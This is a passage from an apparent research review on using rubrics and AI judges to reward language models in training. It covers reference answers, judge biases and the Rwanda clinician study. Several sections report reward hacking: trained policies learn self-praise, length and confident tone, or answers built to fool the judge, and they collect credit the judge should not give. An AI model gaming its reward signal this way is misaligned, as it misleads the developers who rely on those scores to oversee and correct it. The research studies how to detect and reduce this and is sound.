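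The medical gain was larger, up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench. Physicians wrote the criteria for that test, but GPT-4o-mini applied them and had also been the judge during training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the trained model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of generic items, which did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The list missed requirements and common mistakes particular to each question. By contrast, when Kundu and colleagues trained chatbots to behave well, a general instruction worked nearly as well as specific principles.

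Rubrics also made small judges more useful. When Qwen-7B judged medical answers without a rubric, the policy it trained scored 22.0 percent. With rubrics, the policy scored 26.7 percent, close to the 27.9 percent scored when GPT-4o-mini judged with rubrics. But for two mid-sized judges, the gains were less than one point.

In one published science example, the question asked whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the reference answer was a single sentence naming ethanol. From this, o3-mini wrote a rubric of seven items, including one on the polarity of the two solvents. The reference answer could support only the item that checked for ethanol, so the chemistry in the others came from the question or from o3-mini. The question also asked about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and o3-mini copied the word into an item that required an explanation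 of them.

### How much does a reference answer add?

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others to measure the effect of references. HealthBench includes physicians' rubrics, which also allowed a comparison with human-written criteria.

| What the policy learned from | Score on HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
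| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Ratings by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics written without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points over ratings without a rubric, and adding the reference raised it by another 3.9. About two-thirds of the total gain needed no reference answer, which is good evidence that a model's own criteria can improve training. A judge that gives only an overall rating may leave much of its medical knowledge unused.

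A more capable writer did not always produce better rubrics. In a further experiment, models wrote rubrics without references. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2 percent, almost as high as with human-written ones, while o3-mini's led to 32.4 percent and those by Qwen-7B, a model the same size as the policy, led to 31.9 percent. Small differences may be noise, since what appears to be the same training setup scored 35.9 percent in one comparison and 37.2 percent in another. The advantage of having a reference is therefore uncertain, especially for the best rubric writers.

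Policies scored 37.2 percent with or without Pitfall items, and 38.8 percent without the importance labels. A model that writes poor Pitfall items will often miss mistakes like the one in Answer B. Gunjal and colleagues think models have difficulty anticipating common errors. Unclear wording may have contributed too. One medical Pitfall item reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too quickly, which a judge could easily take as a reason to reward the omission.

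### Research plans, where many answers could be good

A research problem may have several promising plans rather than one correct answer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) therefore took its standards for judging plans from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, read each paper and extracted examples, each with a research problem, a rubric listing the features a good plan would need, and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best example from each paper and cut its rubric to ten items.

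One problem was to design a system that keeps improving the instructions language models read before using software tools. Some rubric items restated parts of the request, such as that the system be fully automatic. Others added requirements, such as a rule for when to stop revising, which a model working from the request alone might not have thought of.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. The grader received the rubric and the reference solution, while the model being trained received only the problem. The grader also received seven general guidelines for spotting faults such as vagueness and unnecessary cost. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of these guidelines. Long plans can satisfy more items, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

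Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 problems, with three experts on each. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons. Its plans received an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. On the 33 problems where all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan on 31. The experts also judged 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

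The improvement was uneven. Experts favoured the trained model 77 percent of the time on meeting the stated requirements and 73 percent on likely outcomes, but only 44 percent on clarity and 36 percent on feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict the outcomes.

For medicine and other fields, Goel and colleagues used three leading AI models as judges and measured relative gains of 12 to 22 percent. This evidence is weaker because the AI judges' agreement with the experts on the machine-learning plans was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

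A model trained only on medical problems also produced machine-learning plans that scored 15 percent higher than the original model's. On problems from recent preprints in other fields, it outscored the model trained on preprints. The training probably taught general habits of careful planning, which can transfer to new domains more easily than factual knowledge. Goel and colleagues suggest the training may have mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

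They also measured how much the papers contributed, using a smaller policy with 4 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4 as the final judge. The original policy satisfied 12.0 percent of rubric items, and the fully trained one satisfied 29.7 percent. When the grader had only the general guidelines during training, the policy reached 20.9 percent, so about half the gain did not depend on criteria from the papers. The training method also mattered, since training the policy to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score to 3.4 percent.

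### Criteria for conversation and instructions

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used self-grading on a much larger scale to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. For open-ended requests, K2 wrote several answers and then compared them in pairs. Moonshot supplied written criteria for the comparisons, including rules against flattering the user, and its staff wrote additional rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

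Moonshot used outside feedback to develop K2's judgment. It first trained the critic on collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that better judgment there would carry over to tasks without such answers. This is plausible only if the two kinds of judgment share some underlying skill.

By 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMArena, a website where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking used more than 3,000 votes, but it reflects everything that went into K2, so it can't show how much the self-critique reward contributed.

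The main criteria for K2's critic concerned clarity, engaging conversation and an objective tone, and none directly tested whether an answer was true. Moonshot collected mathematics and science questions with known answers, and it trained a separate judge to find claims that the supplied material did not support. The company acknowledged that its conversational criteria could favour confident answers when more cautious ones would be better. On unsettled scientific questions, this preference could make the policy less accurate.

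In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human preferences to improve the judge's guide to writing criteria, rather than to train the judge. They started with a guide written by experts and trained a model to propose changes to it. A larger model used each version of the guide to judge about 2,000 pairs of answers that people had labelled, and the researchers kept the versions that led to judgments closest to the labels. RLHF typically needs far more labels.

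During training, the judge identifies how two answers differ and writes weighted criteria for comparing them. It scores each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average. To save time, the system compares every answer in a group with one randomly chosen answer, which reduces the number of comparisons for a group of 16 from 120 to 15. The researchers report consistent gains from using this system instead of an ordinary reward model.

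When experts have already written the criteria, applying them can be very cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment in training a model to follow complicated instructions, using 402 prompts with an average of about seven expert-checked rubric items each. Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers, at a total cost of about $12. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became a third shorter, so the model did not cover more items just by writing more. But the researchers measured the gain on the same 81 prompts they had used to choose the best version of the model, which probably inflated it. The same kind of rubric grading also supplied both the reward and the final scores, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how such scores can rise without better answers.

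### Training on criteria the model wrote for itself

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the model being trained proposed a rubric for judging its own written reasoning. The full method also rewards correct final answers, but when the researchers removed that part of the reward for one test, the model's reasoning still improved steadily. When they replaced the rubric scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, its reasoning did not improve, and its performance fell suddenly after about 200 training steps.

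The control with random scores shows that the improvement depended on the content of the rubric scores and was not a side effect of further training. The experiment is among the clearest signs that a model can learn from criteria it wrote itself, but it concerned ways of reasoning, not factual accuracy in science.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the policy write a rubric and then an answer that should satisfy it. With a reward based only on its own rubrics, the policy did better on all six reported scores than one rewarded for meeting "golden" rubrics from an existing collection. On one of them, it scored 57.2 against 54.0. The paper acknowledges that the policy could write a few trivial criteria and then meet them. A separate reward for the format of the output is meant to discourage this. Writing a rubric first may also help the policy plan its answer, so the result doesn't show that its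 rubrics were better standards than the golden ones.

The closest comparison for science from 2026 is *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the same algorithm each time and changed only the source of the rubrics. The model answered 57.3 percent of GPQA questions correctly when trained with rubrics from Google's Gemini, and 57.0 percent with rubrics from the first round of the paper's own iterative method. Scores on academic questions fell in the second round, but the third round produced the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 78.0 percent.

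Rubrics built from a benchmark's own grading criteria did not guarantee the best training signal, even though they matched the final test most closely. The paper suggests that such criteria may be too coarse or cover too little for a model to learn from. A rubric that works well for grading finished answers can therefore be a poor guide for improving them. However, the scores only compare different sources of rubrics and do not measure how much any of them improved on training without rubrics.

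### How much truth came from outside the model?

The studies differ most in what information the criteria or the judge drew on beyond the model's own knowledge. This table starts with the results that used the most outside information.

| Result | Outside information | Who or what measured it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues | A reference answer for each question | Answer key | Up to 7% (relative) over ratings without a rubric |
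| Research plans, Goel and colleagues | A published paper for each problem | Human experts | Preferred in 70% of comparisons |
| Kimi K2's self-critique | Human-written criteria, preference data and verifiable tasks | Users of LMArena | Not measured separately |
| Harmlessness, Bai and colleagues | Human-written principles and helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers | More harmless than with human labels of harm |
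| General principle, Kundu and colleagues | One broad instruction and human helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers | Nearly as harmless as with the 2022 principles |
| Medical rubrics without references, Gunjal and colleagues | None for the rubric writer beyond the question | GPT-4o-mini, using physicians' criteria | From 23.9% to 32.0% |
| Rubrics for reasoning, *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* | No reward for correct final answers | Performance on reasoning tasks | Steady improvement, absent with random rewards |

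The medical rubrics written without references are the best support for the claim that a model's own criteria are enough. The rubric writer had only the question, the gain was large, and the final test used standards that physicians had set. But HealthBench rewards completeness and communication as well as accuracy, and the model that graded the test had also supplied the reward in training. Even if the whole gain was real, it shows only that self-written criteria are better than none, not that they can replace a trusted source. The reasoning experiment supports a similar conclusion for a skill the model may already have had in part.

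Harmlessness training supports the claim that a model can apply a standard people have written. The gains in research planning show that a model can extract a standard from experts' work and use it to train another model. The second result may be more useful to developers, because published papers exist in almost every scientific field, including many for which nobody has written a rubric.

The evidence for scientific accuracy is weaker. Gunjal and colleagues measured a gain against an answer key, but it came from rubrics written with reference answers, and they did not repeat the science experiment without those answers. A direct test would have the policy write its own rubrics for questions in an unfamiliar field, train on them without reference answers, and take an exam whose answers experts had established independently.

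## Which mistakes do judges repeat, and what does training do with them?

Random mistakes by a judge mostly slow training down. A mistake that the judge repeats on the same kind of answer does more damage, because the policy can raise its score by writing more answers of that kind. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without the improvement that developers wanted it to measure. This can happen without any intent on the policy's part, because the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common regardless of why they scored well.

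### Length, format and confident tone

Judges tend to favour long, neatly formatted, confident-sounding answers, even when they are no better than the alternatives. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found similar preferences, including one for answers that include claims of their own quality. Most of those studies date from 2023 to 2025 and tested older judges, but the newer judges in the RubricBench experiments also had particular trouble with pairs where the worse answer looked better. Those pairs were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often these preferences decide ordinary comparisons.

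Some of the preferences probably come from people. Inverse Constitutional AI found that a principle favouring overly long answers matched more than half of people's choices in two large collections. OpenAI researchers Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models trained on human ratings can also pick up unintended biases such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

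Length bias is hard to remove when judging scientific accuracy, because longer answers often contain more correct science. Answer B, for example, includes a true remark about severe cold.

### Labels that say who wrote an answer

A judge's scores also change if the developer says who produced the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 sentences, and the models then rated one another's sets. The models wrote no new text, so a judge could not recognise a model by its style.

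The researchers then told each judge that a set was either its own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labeled as the judge's own. The true source made no significant difference. Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's.

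The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals, which are closer to science. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Without labels, most judges gave higher average scores to their own sets of story elements. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the sets and the leniency of the judges, and left out two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two adjacent scores. This result is compatible with *Verification Mirage*, in which models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A model can accept its own error because it still holds the false belief that produced it, but choosing story elements doesn't depend on such beliefs.

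Developers can avoid the label effect fairly easily by not telling the judge who wrote an answer. The effect should also matter less in group-based training such as GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all the answers to a prompt carry the same label, and the label raises every score by the same amount, the increase cancels out.

### One rule alone or among many

Researchers at Princeton found that judges are more lenient about a rule when they see it among others than when they see it alone. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Six judges checked 500 conversations against these rules, first with a separate request for each rule and then with all the rules at once.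 A conversation that breaks any one rule counts as breaking the set, so the two methods should agree.

They often disagreed. In a blog post about the study, Liao and colleagues describe a user who asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI system said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given the whole set.

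With two rules, the methods disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57, they disagreed on 40 to 80 percent. Some of this increase is expected because there are more checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1 percent of separate checks, and these false alarms were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one in about 44 percent of conversations. But false alarms can't explain the changes in verdicts on individual rules. For each judge, 65 to 79 percent of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency. All six judges were more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the model.

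The judges were interpreting the individual rules differently, not combining their verdicts badly. When they had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list.

The study doesn't establish which interpretation is correct. A judge that sees only the rule "Be creative" may object to a plain factual answer, then rightly drop the objection when it sees the other rules. Liao and colleagues argue that developers should write down which rules take priority, so that a judge does not quietly treat a strict rule as flexible. They tested verdicts on single answers. Equal leniency towards two answers might cancel out when a judge compares them, but they did not test this.

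They tried three remedies:

- **Instructions.** Requiring a verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.
- **Training the judge.** They trained Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to give overall verdicts that matched its earlier rule-by-rule verdicts. Disagreement on new conversations fell from 71 to 38 percent.
- **Rewriting the rules.** A model revised the rules to make them less ambiguous, and the researchers kept the best two of ten attempts. These made 18 and 21 percent of conversations newly consistent and 4 percent newly inconsistent. Both versions had gained statements about priorities and exceptions.

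A judge trained this way gives more consistent verdicts, but they could still be wrong. The researchers didn't test whether training with a more consistent judge produces a better policy.

### Why a rare error can take over

Suppose that one in every 200 answers a policy writes is wrong but scores higher than every correct answer. A developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The probability that this is one of the wrong answers is

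1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

For 10 samples this is about 5 percent, for 100 it is 39 percent, and for 1,000 it is 99 percent.

A test of ranking accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. If the judge made no other mistakes, it would misrank only pairs that contained one of these answers, about 1 percent of all pairs. In a test of 438 pairs, like the one Bai and colleagues used, it would misrank about four. So a judge with 99 percent ranking accuracy could still choose a wrong answer 99 percent of the time when picking the best of 1,000.

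Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. If the wrong answers start at 0.5 percent of the model's output and score 1 point higher than all the others, and β, the weight of the usual penalty, is 0.1, their share rises to about 99 percent under the ideal policy. Real training may stop well before that. But if the model samples answers in groups of 16 per prompt, about 8 percent of groups would contain at least one of the wrong answers, so there would be many chances to reward them over thousands of prompts.

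This is why errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion through theoretical analysis, tracing reward hacking to reward signals that can't distinguish excellent answers from very good ones.

Wang and colleagues tested how a known bias affects training by adding one to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on the score from an ordinary rubric judge, plus a fixed bonus whenever its answer had a chosen feature of wording, format, tone or self-praise. They tested each of the four biases on instruction-following and on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the rewarded feature while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell.

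On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. Most of that gain disappeared with the wording bias (44.4) and the tone bias (43.2). With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1, which is worse than with no training. The researchers chose the size of the bonus for these features, and a real judge's preference for them could be weaker.

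Policies generally found a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to occur in good answers.

### A weak judge credits more and more false successes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied judges with their ordinary flaws and no added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated with the help of reference answers.

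Each subject had two policies, one trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of rubric items. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent of the medical items and 76 percent of the science items.

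The study separates two reasons why a policy's score can rise faster than its quality. The judge may give credit for a rubric item that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every item correctly while the rubric omits something important.

To measure the first, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 training steps and found the items for which the training judge had newly given it credit. They calculated what share of these items, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credited 100 equally weighted items and the whole panel rejected 40, the share would be 40 percent.

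| Effect of training | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |
| Growth in answer length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in answer length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
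| Change in overall rating without a rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall rating without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were not real by the panel's standard. Larger policies did not fix this. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

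They also classified 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36 percent, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 29 percent, the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the other 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer implied but didn't state. For example, the salt rubric asks for an explanation that ice can melt below 0 °C. A lenient judge might credit an answer that says only that salt lowers the freezing point, because the rest seems to follow.

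GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same. A second judge may therefore miss many of the same things as the first, even if it comes from a different company.

These results also bear on the medical gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, since GPT-4o-mini both supplied their rewards and graded their final test. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar check with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised its HealthBench score from 21 to 29 percent by step 200, then slipped to 28 percent by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 32 percent and stayed there. So a weak judge can produce a real improvement, but continuing to train with it wastes effort and can undo part of the gain.

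### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

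The panel rated each answer without rubrics, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised the average rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by about one point. The decline was smaller in science, but the trained model still won only 37.6 percent of overall comparisons there.

A likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90 percent of their weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Less than 9 percent was on items that penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of reward items that the policy satisfied rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of penalty items it satisfied fell from 52 to 50 percent.

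Answers nearly tripled in length and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Satisfying more of the items that ask for content was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims. The policy may simply have made more claims, each no more likely to be false than before. A reader who wants an accurate account of why salt melts ice is still worse off if a longer answer contains two mistakes instead of one.

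The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The researchers did not train a policy on rubrics that give more weight to errors, which would be the obvious test.

### How reliable is the panel?

The panel also consists of language models, so its verdicts are not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 rubric items per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, about as close to the experts as human graders usually are to one another. But GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored in the same range, at 80.

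GPT-OSS-120B's supposed errors are hard to interpret. When it credits an item that the panel rejects, three models outvote one, but none of the four is clearly better at agreeing with experts. Some of the 15 to 28 percent of its credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more secure because that model scored only 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and because the panel rejected a growing share of its credits during training. A constant bias in the panel would not normally produce such a rise.

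The experts checked only how well the panel applied rubrics, not its ratings without them. The instructions for those ratings may also have favoured the untrained model. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score an answer that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it matches the difference between the two models almost exactly. On the other hand, all three judges preferred the shorter answers, although judges usually favour longer ones. Each training setup was also run only once.

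Grading each medical item in a separate request changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points. The leniency that the Princeton study found in long lists of rules may therefore be less of a problem for short rubrics with specific items.

### Stopping early and dropping items

Using a stronger judge throughout training is the most direct remedy, but it can be expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rubric Dropout* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check them every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first, but then GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell.

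Their remedy is to remove a random selection of items from each rubric at every training step. The same shortened rubric is used to score all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one item then earns a reward only on some steps. The results below are for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters. The scores come from the stronger judge, and "late" means the average over the last 200 of 600 steps.

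| Test | Best score, all items | Late score, all items | Late score, about half the items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science test, the policy trained with dropout ended well below the best score that ordinary training reached by about step 200. Stopping training at the right time therefore mattered more than dropout, which raised the best science score only from 67.5 to 69.8 and the best medical score from 31.2 to 31.5. Across three sizes of policy, dropout's largest gains late in training were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropout made no difference in one of the twelve comparisons, and in a separate test, removing 60 percent of the items was slightly worse than removing none.

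Rubrics often contain several items with nearly the same requirement. If two such items each have an independent 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar items as a group, which improved the results further in both subjects and at every size. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the policy's answers made the results worse, with a late medical score of 27.0, below that of ordinary training.

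Dropout could be less suitable for rare factual errors. Yang and colleagues show that it adds the most noise where an answer's advantage depends on a single item. For example, Answer A beats Answer B only because of the Pitfall item about heat. On steps when that item is dropped, training would favour the answer with the false claim or treat the two as equal. The signal should still favour the right answer on average, but it would be less steady than the reward for general completeness.

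To stop early, a developer needs a sign that the policy has passed its best. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that doesn't require another judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubrics ask for. When it stops shrinking, further training probably isn't helping. In all four main runs, this point came within 100 steps of the policy's best score from the panel.

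Stopping there helped modestly. In the medical runs with the weaker judge, training to the end lost between about 0.5 and 1.8 points of the panel's score, while this stopping rule lost 0.1 or less. The rule detects only whether the policy is still learning the rubrics, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the rubrics themselves are incomplete.

### Checking items with a program

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce what the judge has to decide. The researchers, at Huawei, worked on questions about images. Many of these questions have parts that a program can check, such as a number or a time. For those parts, a model copies the relevant value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't fill it in when the answer leaves it out. A judge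 handles the remaining parts. It is given the reference text for them but not the image, which stops it from solving the problem itself and crediting the answer with its own solution.

To test these measures, the researchers constructed 1,000 faulty answers and counted how often the system gave credit that it should have withheld.

| Faulty answers | Full method | Correct values and images visible | No checking program |
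|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

All three versions were about 95 percent accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to prefer the full method. But the other two versions made extra errors that a policy could exploit in training. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to almost one in five of the answers designed to fool it.

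Yu and colleagues also changed how item scores combine. If an answer clearly fails an essential item, its whole reward is zero, however many other items it meets. In the salt example, Answer B scored 0.69 under ordinary weights despite its false claim. If the rubric writer had marked the Pitfall item as essential, Answer B would have scored zero. The rule also prevents a mistake that judges made with human-written rubrics, which was to let several minor items make up for a missing essential one.

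Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Those rewarded only for a correct final answer averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model scored 73.5. The full method's gain over the simpler reward was 0.8 to 1.7 points. Written explanations in science contain fewer values that a program can compare, so the judge would probably have to do more of the checking.

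If no item mentions a mistake, a program can't check for it and dropout can't add the missing item. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding items that penalise particular errors, or updating the rubrics as the policy changes, but they tested neither. A general item such as "contains no incorrect statements" would cover every false claim. The medical rubrics already included some such items, which carried 3.6 percent of the total weight. Giving them more weight would help only if the judge could recognise false claims that the rubric doesn't describe.

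## Which criteria can models not assess?

A model judge can fail on a criterion for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. The model may lack knowledge that people have, or the text it reads may not contain the evidence. The outcome that would settle the question may be years away. Or the criterion may be one that people have to decide for themselves.

| Reason for failure | Example | Test | Could a stronger model overcome it? |
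|---|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks existing knowledge | Whether dissolving table salt gives off heat | Supply the missing fact and ask again | Usually |
| The evidence is not in the text | Whether a team really ran the experiment it describes | See whether experts who read only the text can tell | Only if it can obtain the evidence |
| The outcome lies years ahead | Whether a research idea will prove valuable | Record the ranking now and compare it with later events | Partly, by forecasting better |
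| The standard rests on people's authority | How much risk patients should accept | Settle the facts and see whether it still matters who decides | No |

### Knowledge the judge lacks

Missing knowledge is the easiest of these problems to fix. If a judge accepts the claim that dissolving table salt gives off heat, a developer can add the measured heat change to the judge's instructions and repeat the question. If the verdict changes, the error was due only to missing knowledge.

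Newer models also need less of this help, since they know more settled science. They have become much better at research methods too. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes an experiment in which Ruslan Rust's team asked 15 models to find errors planted in papers on clinical trials. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 percent of them, and the weakest model found more than half. Human reviewers of the same papers found 27 percent in a 2008 study, but nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one serious enough to reject the paper.

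A model judge may have more trouble with knowledge that local practitioners share but have seldom written down than with the standards for a clinical trial, which appear in many published guidelines.

### Local clinicians and AI judges in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on medical advice for community health workers in Rwanda. The health workers had written questions they might ask a clinician, and five language models and local clinicians had answered them. The researchers randomly sampled 524 questions, each with up to six answers, so the judges rated about 3,000 answers.

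Six Rwandan general practitioners provided the reference scores, rating answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias. Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met with a supervisor to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 items on which the clinicians could not agree.

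Five AI judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scoring. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95 percent probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. A weighted average of three judges matched the clinicians on five, although the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores.

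Even a match is weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than it seems, because the test compares average scores. A judge that overrated half the answers and underrated the other half by the same amount would pass. When the researchers compared how pairs of raters ordered the answers, the average correlation was 0.51 between two AI judges, 0.37 between two clinicians and only 0.24 between an AI judge and a clinician. The AI judges therefore shared a standard to some extent, but it differed from the clinicians' standard, so a developer who took agreement among models as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

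No AI judge matched the clinicians on demographic bias, which covered unfair differences by age, gender, race, ethnicity or economic status. The AI judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some of them. Such scores are useless for training, because a criterion cannot affect which answer ranks higher if every answer to a question gets the same mark on it. Averaging the judges' scores did not help, because they all missed the bias.

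Ignorance of Rwanda doesn't fully explain this, since the judges did not fail in the same way on understanding of the local context. They may not have known what biased advice looks like in a Rwandan clinic, or may have had a different idea of what counts as bias. A developer could find out which by giving the judges several biased answers with the clinicians' explanations, then testing them on new answers. Williams and colleagues gave every judge the same plain instructions, and accept that local guidelines or explained examples might narrow the gap.

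Other medical studies suggest that this kind of preparation helps. *HealthBench* reports that GPT-4.1 matched human judges on all 34 criteria tested. Physicians wrote the rubrics, so they had already supplied much of the knowledge the judge needed. The criteria are specific to each case, such as whether an answer gives the dose of a medicine, and the judge only has to mark them as met or not met. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) also reports that a judge with a structured, clinically grounded procedure closely reproduced physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions about medical procedures.

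The clinicians' scores are not ground truth either. Williams and colleagues point out that a model might disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the right answer. The clinicians also tended to rate fellow clinicians' answers higher. The researchers treat this as a bias, but it could partly reflect qualities that the models' answers lacked.

### Evidence that is not in the text

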